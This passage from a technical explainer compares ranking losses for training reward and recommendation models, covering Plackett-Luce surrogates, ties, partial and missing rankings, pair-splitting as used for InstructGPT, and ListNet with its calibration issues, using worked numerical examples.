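Here $G$ is the good group and $W$ is the total worth of all the items. For "A and B above C", the surrogate probability is 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.36, about half the exact value. They prove that the surrogate probability never exceeds the exact one, and that the exact one is at most $(1+U/V)^{k-1}$ times larger, where $k$ is the number of good items and $U$ and $V$ are the total worths of the good and bad groups. In the example, this bound is 10 and the actual ratio is 1.96. The bound tightens when the bad group has more or stronger items. With one good item, the two probabilities are equal and both give the top-choice loss.

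The surrogate bounds the loss but has a different minimiser. Setting its gradient to zero shows that, at the minimum, each softmax probability equals the frequency with which the response lands in the good group, divided by $k$. If annotators follow Plackett-Luce with worths 6, 3 and 1 and always put two responses in the good group, those frequencies are 0.924, 0.783 and 0.293. The surrogate therefore learns top-choice probabilities of 0.46, 0.39 and 0.15 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. No response can get a probability above $1/k$. The order is still right, which is what a recommender needs, and Zhu, Steck and colleagues report better recommendations than several DPO-based baselines. But a developer who wants the Plackett-Luce probabilities should use the exact sum. For nine responses, the recursion has at most 512 subsets, so it takes negligible computation compared with running the network.

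Both methods extend to several ordered groups, such as good, fair and poor. The likelihood is then a product with one factor for each group except the last. In each factor, that group counts as the good one and all the lower groups combined count as the bad one.

### Partial orders from automatic checks

The same sum works for any set of comparisons that don't contradict one another. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, apply it to programs checked by several automatic tests. One program ranks above another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. In their example, program 1 passes the first two tests, program 2 only the third and program 3 only the first. Program 1 beats program 3, and the tests don't rank program 2 against either. The rankings 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-1-3 are all compatible with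 this. If the programs have worths 6, 3 and 1, the probabilities of these rankings are 0.450, 0.150 and 0.257, which add up to 0.857, or 6/7. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that program 1 beats program 3, which doesn't depend on the worth of program 2.

Leaving two programs unordered is different from giving them equal rewards. If program 2 had to have the same reward as each of the other two, those two would also have equal rewards, and the known improvement between them would be lost.

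Yamashita and colleagues tested the method on a small program-writing task with 60 checks. It reached a 90% chance of a fully correct program in all five runs for each of three targets, after roughly 100,000 sampled programs. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete success never reached that level within 512,000 samples, and rewarding the share of checks passed succeeded in 7 of 15 runs. A variant that kept the likelihood but ordered programs by their share of passed checks needed more samples on two targets and failed in two runs on the third, so at least part of the gain came from the partial order itself. With eight responses per prompt, computing the exact sum added less than 0.1% to training time in their coding experiments. These results concern learning speed, not calibration, because a given program always gets the same test results and there are no choice frequencies for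 the model to recover.

### Ties

Plackett-Luce cannot produce ties, because two continuous waiting times never coincide. Turner and colleagues distinguish two meanings of a tie. The annotator may have a strict order that the label is too coarse to record, in which case the loss should sum over the compatible rankings, as it does for unordered groups. Or "equally good" may be a real outcome, in which case the model must give it its own probability.

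Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, supply one. At each stage the annotator may pick a single response or a tied set $T$ of $t$ responses, with probability proportional to

$$\delta_t\left(\prod_{i\in T} w_i\right)^{1/t},\qquad \delta_1 = 1$$

The parameters $\delta_2, \delta_3, \ldots$ set how common ties of each size are, and training estimates them together with the scores. Two equally good responses tie with probability $\delta_2/(2+\delta_2)$. When Turner and colleagues reanalyzed an old taste test of six brands of chocolate pudding, they estimated $\delta_2$ at 0.75, so two equal brands would tie 27% of the time. Given that no tie occurs, the choice probabilities are the usual softmax. The likelihood of a ranking with ties is the product of the probabilities of the sets chosen at successive stages. The denominator at each stage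 sums over every set of remaining responses that could be chosen, up to 511 sets for nine responses.

Henderson instead makes the waiting times discrete, so responses with the same waiting time tie. Raising the overall level of the probabilities that a wait ends at each time step makes ties more common, and the model approaches Plackett-Luce as those probabilities shrink towards zero.

Developers might break ties with a coin flip or drop them. The following table shows the effect on A and B, which have worths 6 and 3, so their odds are 2 to 1. In the first column, ties follow Davidson-Luce with $\delta_2 = 1$. In the second, the annotator declares a tie whenever the values she perceives for A and B differ by less than 0.69.

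| | Davidson-Luce ties | Ties when values are close |
|---|---|---|
| A wins outright | 0.453 | 0.500 |
| B wins outright | 0.227 | 0.200 |
| Tie | 0.320 | 0.300 |
| Odds after dropping ties | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Odds after coin flips | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Breaking ties by coin flip pulls the odds towards even in both columns, as does counting each tie as half a win for each response in an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Dropping ties only shrinks the sample if they follow Davidson-Luce, but it exaggerates the gap between responses if annotators declare a tie whenever they find a pair too close to call. For a single tied pair, summing over compatible rankings is equivalent to dropping the tie, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the loss is zero. None of these methods lets the trained model predict how often future comparisons will end in a tie, a limitation Henderson notes of models without ties in general.

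If only the order matters and data are plentiful, how ties are handled may make little difference. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) compared 72 methods, with and without explicit ties, for ranking 20 language models on mathematics questions. On each question, the models that solved it tied above those that didn't. After 80 attempts per question, most methods gave nearly the same order as ranking by average accuracy.

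### When missing ranks bias the result

Dropping close pairs is one way that missing ranks can bias a loss. The developer can ignore why ranks are missing if, given the full ranking, the chance of the omission depends only on the part of the ranking that is still visible. If an annotator stops after two places because she has found two good responses, the top-k loss is not biased, but it is biased if her decision to stop depends on how she would order the rest. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) gives an extreme case, in which an item stays in the record only when it came last, so it appears to be the worst item however good it is.

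They study a milder process, called rank-dependent coarsening. A random draw, or a fixed rule, decides which places in the ranking to keep, without regard to which items occupy them. Top-k lists are one example. Another is a developer who ranks a whole set but saves only the best and worst responses as a training pair. If the loss treats the saved pair as an ordinary comparison, the probabilities are generally wrong. For worths 6, 3 and 1, the saved pairs show these win rates:

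| Pair | True probability | First and second kept | First and last kept | Second and last kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.667 | 0.636 | 0.778 | 0.667 |
| A over C | 0.857 | 0.692 | 0.931 | 0.857 |
| B over C | 0.750 | 0.563 | 0.794 | 0.750 |

Keeping only the top two responses understates the differences between responses, because a weak response is included only when it ranked well. Keeping the best and worst overstates the differences. Keeping the last two gives the correct differences because the final stage of Plackett-Luce is an ordinary choice between two responses. Picking two places uniformly at random also removes the bias, because it is the same as picking two responses at random. The developer can also keep the missing responses in the likelihood, as the top-k loss does.

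Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that any such selection of places preserves the order under Plackett-Luce. If two responses appear together in the saved pairs, the one with the higher worth wins more often. This can fail when the rankings don't follow Plackett-Luce. Suppose 80% of annotators rank ABC, 10% BCA and 10% CBA, and the developer keeps only the last two places. A beats each rival in 80% of the full rankings but loses every saved comparison.

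### Scoring a short list of probabilities

A model's prediction can also be incomplete. It might give only a 60% chance that A ranks first and a 30% chance that B does, or probabilities for only the three most likely of the 362,880 possible rankings of nine responses. In *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, Resin (2023) calls this a probabilistic top-$k$ list, meaning the $k$ most likely outcomes and their probabilities. It is a forecast, whereas the annotator's top-$k$ list is an observed outcome.

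Resin scores such a list by dividing the leftover probability equally among the unlisted outcomes and applying a proper loss to the result. The loss must treat all outcomes alike, as the log loss and the Brier score do. The Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. Resin proves that if the loss is strictly proper, only a true top-k list achieves the lowest expected score among lists of that length.

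The proof requires that no unlisted outcome receive more probability than a listed one. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. Without this condition, a list giving A 0.6 and C 0.1 would leave the correct 0.3 for B, so it would score as well as the correct list despite naming the wrong runner-up. When a list breaks the condition, Resin removes its least likely entries until the rest satisfy it, scores what remains and adds a penalty.

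Extending a true list never worsens its expected score, so lists of different lengths can be compared. In the worked example, listing only A at 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.56, and adding B at 0.3 lowers it to 0.54, the score of the full distribution. Resin recommends the Brier score over the log loss here because the log loss can penalise short lists heavily for getting tiny probabilities wrong. If one of five outcomes has probability 0.99 and another has 0.01, a true one-item list scores 25% worse than the full distribution under the log loss but only 0.4% worse under the Brier score.

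## Splitting a ranking into pairs

A developer can also break each ranking into the pairs it contains and train on them with the Bradley-Terry loss. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The pair-splitting loss adds up the negative log-probabilities of all of them:

$$L_{\text{pair}}(s;\pi)=\sum_{j<k}\log\left(1+e^{-(s_{\pi_j}-s_{\pi_k})}\right)$$

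With worths 6, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, the ranking ABC splits into the pairs A over B, A over C and B over C, which have Bradley-Terry probabilities 2/3, 6/7 and 3/4. The pairwise loss is the sum of the negative natural logs of these probabilities, 0.85, which is close to the Plackett-Luce loss of 0.80 for the full ranking.

The product of the three probabilities is 0.43, but this isn't the probability of ABC, because multiplying them assumes that the comparisons are independent. In a single ranking, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Independent comparisons could go in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The two circles have a combined probability of 1/7 here, so the products for the six real rankings add up to only 6/7. Statisticians call such a product a composite likelihood. Each factor is the correct probability of part of the data, but multiplying them ignores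 the dependence between the parts. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) shows when the method recovers the true scores. A developer who trains this way and wants the probability of a ranking should put the learned scores into the Plackett-Luce formula instead of multiplying the pair probabilities.

### How InstructGPT used pairs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the best-known use of the loss, OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT. Annotators ranked 4 to 9 responses per prompt to collect comparisons faster. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within one pass. With nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass through shuffled data can update the model on the same response eight times. OpenAI's reward models already tended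 to overfit after one pass, and this repetition had the same effect as training for more passes.

OpenAI fixed this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into a single batch element. The network scores each of the K responses once, the loss compares the two scores in every pair, and the network is updated once. The paper reports much better accuracy and log loss on validation data. The change also saves computation. For nine responses, the network processes 9 texts instead of the 72 in 36 separate pairs.

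InstructGPT's loss also divides by the number of pairs, so every prompt counts equally. Lambert describes this as typical practice and explains that the prompts with the most responses would otherwise dominate the loss.

The resulting models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of annotators who had supplied training data and 69.6% of the preferences of other annotators. Annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A model can exceed that rate, because one that always predicts the majority's choice will match a random annotator more often than a second random annotator would.

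### A gradient made of ranks

Take the derivative of the loss with respect to $s_i$. Each pair containing response $i$ contributes the predicted probability that $i$ wins, minus 1 if it did win. The total is the number of wins the model predicted minus the number that occurred. A response in place $r_i$ has $K-r_i$ wins, so the same quantity can be written in ranks:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{pair}}}{\partial s_i}=r_i-\hat r_i,\qquad \hat r_i=1+\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{w_j}{w_i+w_j}$$

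Here $\hat r_i$ is the mean rank that the model predicts for $i$ (1 is best). Gradient descent moves each score in the direction of the predicted rank minus the observed rank, so a response's score rises when it places better than predicted. In the worked example, the predicted ranks are 1.48, 1.92 and 2.61. After the ranking ABC, the derivatives are −0.48 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.39 for C. These are slightly larger in magnitude than the full-ranking loss's derivatives of −0.40, 0.05 and 0.35.

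Han and Xu show that at the best-fitting scores, each response's mean observed rank matches its mean predicted rank. For a fixed response set, the loss therefore uses only the mean ranks from the data, which matters when annotators' rankings don't follow Plackett-Luce.

An annotator's mistakes affect the two losses differently. With nine responses, the derivative of the full-ranking loss can approach 8 only when an excellent response is mistakenly ranked last. The derivative of the pair-splitting loss can approach 8 in magnitude either then or when a terrible response is ranked first.

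### What the pairs recover

The dependence between pairs does not bias the learned scores. Expected values add even when the terms are dependent, so the expected pair-splitting loss is a sum of log losses, one for each pair. Each log loss is lowest when the predicted pairwise probability is correct. If annotators follow Plackett-Luce, the true scores make every pairwise probability correct, and the only other scores that do so are the true scores with the same constant added to each.

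Han and Xu prove this for overlapping response sets as well, provided the sets connect all the items. They also prove that the largest error in any score shrinks to zero as the numbers of items and rankings grow together, if the comparisons are dense enough.

The loss is therefore strictly proper for scores within the Plackett-Luce family, and for pairwise probabilities in general. For ranking distributions, it is proper but not strictly proper. The equal and unequal distributions in the earlier example from Thies and colleagues share all their pairwise probabilities, so predicting either gives an expected pair-splitting loss of 2.08, whichever is true. The log loss on whole rankings distinguishes them. If the unequal distribution is true, the expected loss is 1.56 for predicting it and 1.79 for predicting the equal one.

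Scores can still become infinite after a ranking is split into pairs. Zhao and Xia show that the loss reaches its minimum at finite scores only if a chain of observed wins leads from every response to every other. If a developer keeps all the pairs, this condition is the same as for the full-ranking loss, so training on one ranking per prompt can make the scores just as overconfident.

### Precision from the same number of rankings

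Both losses recover the true scores as the number of rankings grows, but the full-ranking loss needs fewer rankings to reach the same precision. The comparison is simplest when all $K$ responses have equal worth and $n$ annotators rank the same set. We define each loss's information per ranking, $c$, so that the variance of an estimated gap between two scores is about $2/(nc)$.

For the full-ranking loss, the information comes from the curvature of the expected loss. At a stage with $m$ responses left, the softmax contributes $1/m^2$ for every two responses that remain. Any two given responses both remain with probability $m(m-1)/(K(K-1))$. Multiply the two, add over the stages, and multiply by K to get the units of $c$:

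$$c_{\text{full}}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m=2}^{K}\frac{m-1}{m}=\frac{K-H_K}{K-1},\qquad H_K=1+\tfrac12+\cdots+\tfrac1K$$

The top-choice loss has only the stage with $m=K$, so its information is $K\cdot 1/K^2=1/K$.

For pairs, the curvature is 1/4 for every two responses, which would give $c=K/4$ if the comparisons were independent. The gradient would then have a variance of $(K-1)/4$ for each response. Its actual variance is that of a random rank between 1 and K, which is $(K^2-1)/12$, larger by a factor of $(K+1)/3$. Dividing by this factor gives

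$$c_{\text{pair}}=\frac{K}{4}\cdot\frac{3}{K+1}=\frac{3K}{4(K+1)}$$

| Responses | Full ranking | All pairs | Top choice | All pairs, wrongly assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.563 | 0.333 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.771 | 0.675 | 0.111 | 2.250 |

Han and Xu's general variance formulas, which cover unequal worths, reduce to the same ratios when the worths are equal.

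When all responses have equal worths, a developer who splits rankings into pairs needs about 6% more rankings for the same precision with four responses, and about 14% more with nine. The increase never exceeds a third for rankings of any length. For the worths 6, 3 and 1, it is under 1% for the gap between A and B, 6% for A and C, and 9% for B and C. A developer who collects only top choices among four equal responses needs about 2.6 times as many of them as full rankings.

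A developer who treats the pairs from one ranking as independent comparisons gets standard errors that are 23% too small with four responses (six pairs) and 45% too small with nine (last column of the table). The correct formula uses both the curvature of the loss and the variance of its gradient, with the variance computed per ranking instead of per pair. For pairs, Han and Xu note, this formula needs only the probabilities for two or three items at a time. By their count, the full-ranking loss takes 720 times as much computation for rankings of eight, and in their simulations its scores are only slightly more precise. They therefore recommend pairs as a practical way to quantify uncertainty.

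For training itself, pairs have no comparable speed advantage, because running the network takes almost all the computation under either loss.

The same calculation gives the best weighting for response sets of different sizes. When the worths are nearly equal, precision is highest if the sum over a set's pairs is weighted in proportion to $1/(K+1)$, so each pair from a set of nine should count half as much as a pair from a set of four. InstructGPT's averaging makes it count a sixth as much, which discards some of the extra information in the longer rankings. Under Plackett-Luce, both weightings give the same scores with unlimited data.

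### Which pairs a developer can leave out

A developer might keep only adjacent pairs, first against second and second against third, because these imply the rest of the ranking. This gives the wrong probabilities. In the worked example, A and B are next to each other in ABC, BAC, CAB and CBA, and A is ahead in 64.0% of those cases instead of the correct 66.7%. The omitted rankings, ACB and BCA, favour A by 3.5 to 1, so leaving them out makes B look stronger than it is. Fitting one set of scores to all the adjacent pairs gives:

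| Pair | True probability | Learned from adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.667 | 0.627 |
| B over C | 0.750 | 0.714 |
| A over C | 0.857 | 0.808 |

Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, identified general classes of splits that do and do not recover the Plackett-Luce parameters. Their estimator matches moments of the data instead of maximising a likelihood. Zhao and Xia show that the pair-splitting loss recovers the parameters if and only if the response in each place is compared with every response below it, with the same weight on all of those comparisons. This weight can differ between places, and can be zero for some of them.

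Such splits work because they preserve the ratio of the two responses' worths. Suppose $i$ and $j$ both remain at some stage, and the remaining worths sum to $W$. The annotator chooses $i$ next with probability $w_i/W$ and $j$ with probability $w_j/W$. If the developer compares the chosen response with everything left, wins for $i$ over $j$ and for $j$ over $i$ occur in the ratio $w_i$ to $w_j$, as Bradley-Terry requires. Adjacent pairs lack this guarantee because they compare the chosen response only with the one the annotator chooses next. To prove that no other split works, Zhao and Xia reduce the remaining cases to a split that keeps only the first and last responses, and show that it gives the wrong scores.

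The condition also determines which ways of making one training pair per prompt recover the true scores. Pairing the best response with the worst exaggerates the gaps between scores, as the previous section showed. Pairing the best with a randomly chosen other response recovers the true scores, because every other response is equally likely to be its opponent. Pairing the best with every other response also recovers them, but when all worths are equal the information is only $1/K$, the same as for the top-choice loss.

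Weighting pairs by the winner's place can also recover the precision lost by splitting a ranking into pairs. When all scores are equal, the pairwise gradient from a stage with $m$ responses left is $m/2$ times the full-ranking loss's gradient for that stage, so unweighted pairs give too much weight to the early stages. Dividing each stage's pair losses by $m$ removes this imbalance and restores the information of the full ranking.

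Weights can also depend on which two responses are being compared, as long as the weight is the same whichever one ranks higher. Zhao and Xia gave more weight to closely matched pairs in simulations with ten items whose true scores were spread between 0 and 5. With large datasets, this was more precise than a split without such weights but took longer to compute. An algorithm that approximates the full-ranking solution was more precise than either split, but also slower.

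Weighting some places in the ranking more than others relies on the Plackett-Luce assumption that annotators' errors are Gumbel. Zhao and Xia prove that if the errors are Gaussian instead, and the developer uses the Gaussian formula for the pairwise probabilities, the loss recovers the true scores only when every pair of places has the same weight. The weights can still depend on which two responses are compared. A developer who doubts the Gumbel assumption therefore has a reason to keep all the pairs without weighting them by place, despite the small loss of precision.

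### Pairs from partial rankings

Keeping every available pair is safe for complete rankings but not for all partial ones. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) discusses annotators who report only which item is in a certain place and which items are above and below it. Splitting such a report into all the pairs it implies leaves an error that does not vanish even with infinite data.

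Labels that sort responses into good and bad have the same problem. Suppose annotators follow the worked example but report only which two responses are good. Splitting "A and B above C" into A over C and B over C, and the other labels in the same way, gives probabilities that are all too high, at 0.740 for A over B, 0.765 for B over C and 0.903 for A over C.

The remedy is to use only responses whose exact place is known, and to compare each one only with those below it. A top-k list gives the exact place of each ranked response, so a developer can pair each one with every response below it and make no pairs among the unranked ones. When responses are only labeled good or bad and each group has at least two, no response's exact place is known, so no pairs remain. The exact sum over compatible rankings from the previous section is then the better choice.

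Khetan and Oh also propose an intermediate method in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016). It keeps larger pieces of a partial ranking intact, up to a chosen size, and multiplies their likelihoods as if they were independent. Larger pieces take more computation but preserve information that pairs discard.

### A robotics experiment with both losses

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, compared the full-ranking and pair-splitting losses for training a simulated robot arm. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked K images of the arm at work by progress on the task. A reward model learned from these rankings, and the arm's control policy learned from the reward model. Each run used 728 ranking requests, four in each of 182 rounds. Runs with either loss used the same number and length of rankings, but each run collected its own,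 so the training data were not identical.

The table gives the average success rate over five runs, with the full-ranking loss first and pair-splitting second.

| Task | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 74% / 83% | 86% / 84% | 81% / 89% |
| Close a door | 40% / 44% | 48% / 52% | 54% / 47% |
| Press a button | 22% / 36% | 41% / 45% | 26% / 7% |

Pair-splitting did better in six of the nine comparisons and averaged 54% across all nine, compared with 52% for full rankings. The only difference that looked significant was for pressing a button with K = 5 (p = 0.045), but after correction for multiple comparisons its p-value was 0.405. Katkuri and colleagues nevertheless cite this result as evidence that keeping the whole ranking can help, though they advise caution.

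The experiment is too small to detect the differences in precision that the theory predicts. Success rates varied so much between runs that standard errors reached 22 percentage points, which would hide the effect of having a few percent more or fewer rankings. Even a baseline that used the same number of requests but compared only two images in each averaged 55% success over the three tasks. A vision-language model may also rank five similar images less reliably than two, which would offset the extra information in a longer ranking. Finally, the experiment measured whether the arm completed its task, which is weak evidence of how accurate the reward model's choice probabilities are.

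Katkuri and colleagues also cite Lee, Yi and Oh, who found that a method that splits rankings into pairs ran faster and performed better in practice than a Plackett-Luce method trained on the same kind of ranking feedback.

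## Training on graded scores with ListNet and related losses

Annotators sometimes rate responses from, say, 1 to 5 instead of ranking them, and AI judges often give marks out of 10. A developer can sort the responses by rating and train on the resulting order, including ties, with the losses described so far, but this discards the sizes of the gaps between ratings. Using the gaps requires a rule for converting rating points into probabilities, which can't be derived from the ratings alone.

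### ListNet

Cao, Qin and colleagues proposed such a rule for document search in 2007 and called it ListNet. Bruch (2021), in *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, gives the formulas. The softmax of the ratings $y_i$ is the target, the softmax of the scores $s_i$ is the prediction, and the loss is the cross-entropy between them:

$$t_i=\frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad L=-\sum_{i=1}^{K} t_i\log p_i$$

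The derivative of the ListNet loss with respect to $s_i$ is $p_i-t_i$. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the absolute derivatives add up to at most 2 however long the list is. Under the full-ranking loss, a single response can have a derivative close to $K-1$.

Different annotators give different ratings, so the target varies while the prediction stays the same. The loss is linear in the target, which means that its expected value is

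$$\mathbb{E}[L]=-\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}[t_i]\log p_i$$

This has its minimum at $p_i=\mathbb{E}[t_i]$, by the same argument as for any log loss. ListNet therefore recovers the average target.

If the targets record choices, their average is a set of top-choice probabilities. An annotator who picks A contributes a target of 1 for A and 0 for the rest, so the average is the share of annotators who pick each response, and ListNet becomes the top-choice loss. Using those shares directly as targets has the same effect. If each target is a softmax of ratings, the average need not equal those shares. Suppose 60% of annotators rate A at 4 and B at 3, and the other 40% rate A at 2 and B at 5.

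| Method | Probability for A |
|---|---|
| Share of annotators who rate A higher | 0.600 |
| ListNet on each annotator's ratings | 0.458 |
| ListNet on the average ratings | 0.354 |

ListNet puts B first because a lead of three points counts for more than a lead of one. A developer may want strong preferences to count for more, but 0.458 then measures how strongly people feel and poorly predicts how often they choose A. Averaging the ratings before applying the softmax moves the result further from the choice frequency.

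### The unit of the ratings

Even with a single annotator, the target depends on the scale. The table shows the same judgement of A, B and C on three scales.

| Ratings | Target for A | Target for B | Target for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 2 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| The same, divided by five | 0.422 | 0.346 | 0.232 |
| The same, out of 100 (100, 80, 40) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The softmax converts a one-point difference in ratings to odds of about 2.7 to 1, whatever a point means to the annotator. If response A is rated 20 points above response B on a 100-point scale, the target odds of A over B are about 485 million to 1.

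*Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of ListNet whose target is each label divided by the sum of the labels. This removes the dependence on the scale's unit, since ratings of 5, 4 and 2 give the same target as 1, 0.8 and 0.4, namely 0.455, 0.364 and 0.182. But the target now depends on where the scale starts. If the developer relabels a 1-to-5 scale as 0 to 4, ratings of 5, 4 and 2 become 4, 3 and 1, and the target becomes 0.500, 0.375 and 0.125. Adding a constant to every rating doesn't change a softmax target.

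A developer can estimate the value of a rating point from a sample in which annotators both rate the responses and pick a favourite. The developer divides all ratings by a constant, chosen to minimise the top-choice loss on those picks. If each extra point multiplies the odds of being picked by 1.5 in the sample, the constant is about 2.5, and ratings of 5, 4 and 2 give targets of 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15. This method assumes that a step from 4 to 5 changes the odds as much as a step from 1 to 2, and that annotators use the scale alike. Both assumptions are open to doubt. *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) cites a long line of psychological research showing that people are inconsistent when they assign numbers to several objects, and other work showing that they are good at comparing two. Collecting choices is therefore safer when the goal is to recover choice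 probabilities.

### Why a correct order can have the higher loss

Zhu and Klabjan (2020), in *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings*, object that a low ListNet loss does not always mean a correct order. In their example, two documents have ratings of 2 and 1. Scores of 20 and 1 rank them correctly but give a higher loss than scores of 1 and 2, which rank them in the wrong order.

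The arithmetic is easy to check. The targets are 0.731 and 0.269. For a score gap of $g$ in favour of the better document, the loss is

$$L=\log(1+e^{-g})+0.269\,g$$

The loss is 5.11 at $g=19$ and 1.04 at $g=-1$, with a minimum of 0.58 at $g=1$. Any gap above about 3.8 in the correct order has a higher loss than a gap of 1 in the wrong order.

This follows from using a proper loss. The target gives the lower-rated document a 27% chance of being the top choice, while scores of 20 and 1 give it a chance of about one in 180 million. If 27% of people chose that document, the prediction would be badly overconfident and should receive a high loss. Zhu and Klabjan's objection applies when the developer wants only an order, or when the 27% does not come from observed disagreement. The objection also depends on the rating scale, because with ratings of 20 and 10, the correctly ordered scores would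 have a loss of about 0.001 and the wrongly ordered ones 1.31.

Zhu and Klabjan propose a loss that works down the rating levels from the top. Each response competes in a softmax against only the lower-rated responses, with a weight of $2^r-1$ for rating $r$. If A, B, C and D are rated 3, 3, 2 and 1, the loss models the choice of A from {A, C, D}, B from {B, C, D}, and C from {C, D}. Extreme scores in the right order now have a low loss, but the probabilities it recovers are wrong even if annotators follow Plackett-Luce. With only three responses, where A and B are good and C is bad, the loss splits the label into A over C and B over C, which exaggerates the gaps between scores.

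### Tying the scores to an absolute scale

Like all losses based on Plackett-Luce, ListNet does not determine the overall level of the scores. Bai and colleagues fix the level by combining ListNet with a loss on each response separately. They work with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a user clicked on a search result. Let $P_i$ be the probability of a yes for item $i$, and let $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The logistic loss, which is the log loss on each label, is smallest when $\sigma(s_i)=P_i$. A score of 0 then means an even chance of a yes for any item and any query.

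Simply adding ListNet to the logistic loss creates a conflict. Suppose the probabilities of a yes are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for A, B and C. The logistic loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by 1.79, the difference in their log-odds. With labels divided by their sum as targets, ListNet is lowest when the gap is $\log(0.9/0.6)=0.41$, so no set of scores minimises both losses.

Bai and colleagues resolve the conflict by replacing the exponential in ListNet's softmax with the sigmoid $\sigma$:

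$$L=-(1-\alpha)\sum_i\big[y_i\log\sigma(s_i)+(1-y_i)\log(1-\sigma(s_i))\big]-\frac{\alpha}{C}\sum_i y_i\log\frac{\sigma(s_i)}{\sum_j\sigma(s_j)}$$

Here $C=\sum_j y_j$ is the number of yes labels, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. If $\sigma(s_i)=P_i$, the shares in the last term are 0.9/1.8, 0.6/1.8 and 0.3/1.8, which the ranking term is meant to recover. The combination is called regression-compatible.

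Their proof that both terms have the same minimum replaces each label with its average, which is exact only if $C$ is the same every time users label the list. Suppose two items receive a yes independently, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing by $C$ makes the ranking term lowest when $\sigma(s_1)$ is 2.67 times $\sigma(s_2)$, instead of 2 times. Leaving out the division removes the mismatch, and lists with more yes labels then count for more.

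The combination worked well when Bai and colleagues tested it on three collections of search data. The table shows their results on Web30K, which has about 31,500 queries with an average of 119 documents each. NDCG, defined below, measures the quality of the order, and higher is better. For the log loss, lower is better, and predicting a probability of one half for every document would give 0.693.

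| Training loss | NDCG, top ten places | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.4626 | 0.600 |
| ListNet | 0.4578 | 23.77 |
| ListNet, scores rescaled afterwards | 0.4578 | 0.610 |
| Logistic plus ListNet | 0.4665 | 0.624 |
| Regression-compatible | 0.4680 | 0.603 |

ListNet's log loss is very large because it is computed as if the scores were absolute log-odds, which ListNet isn't trained to produce. Rescaling the finished scores with a fitted slope and intercept removes nearly all of the error without changing the order. The regression-compatible loss gives a slightly lower log loss than rescaled ListNet and a better order, but the logistic loss still has the lowest log loss on this dataset. In a live test on YouTube's search, the regression-compatible loss raised the click rate by 0.66% compared with the existing model, and YouTube adopted it.

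For model responses, the labels could record whether an annotator finds each response acceptable. The trained score would then justify using the same threshold for every prompt, which rankings alone cannot do. But the score would not give choice probabilities, because annotators who accept A 90% of the time and B 60% of the time could prefer A to B in almost any proportion of the cases where they accept both.

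### Losses built for ranking metrics

Search engineers usually judge a model by its order alone. Their most common measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Each item contributes a gain of $2^{y_i}-1$, divided by a discount that grows with its place $r_i$ in the model's order:

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{2^{y_i}-1}{\log_2(1+r_i)},\qquad \text{NDCG}=\frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best order}}$$

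Ratings of 5, 4 and 2 have gains of 31, 15 and 3, and the best order has a DCG of 41.96. Mistakes near the top lower NDCG the most. Swapping the last two responses lowers it from 1 to 0.96, swapping the first two lowers it to 0.86, and reversing the list lowers it to 0.67.

A small change in the scores usually leaves the order of the items unchanged, so NDCG stays the same and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Developers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate. LambdaMART, a widely used method based on decision trees, specifies a gradient directly instead of deriving it from a loss. It multiplies the Bradley-Terry gradient of each pair by the change in NDCG from swapping the two items. Bruch notes that nobody knows which loss has this gradient, which makes it hard to say what the method recovers.

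Bruch instead keeps ListNet's cross-entropy and changes the target to

$$t_i=\frac{2^{y_i}-\gamma_i}{\sum_j(2^{y_j}-\gamma_j)},\qquad 0\le\gamma_i\le1$$

When every $\gamma_i$ is zero, this is ListNet with all ratings multiplied by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The metric's gain formula now sets the scale of the ratings, still without using people's choices.

Bruch proves that a low loss guarantees a certain NDCG. An item's place is one plus the number of items with higher scores. Each such item has $e^{s_j-s_i}>1$, so

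$$r_i\;\le\;\sum_j e^{s_j-s_i}=\frac{1}{p_i}$$

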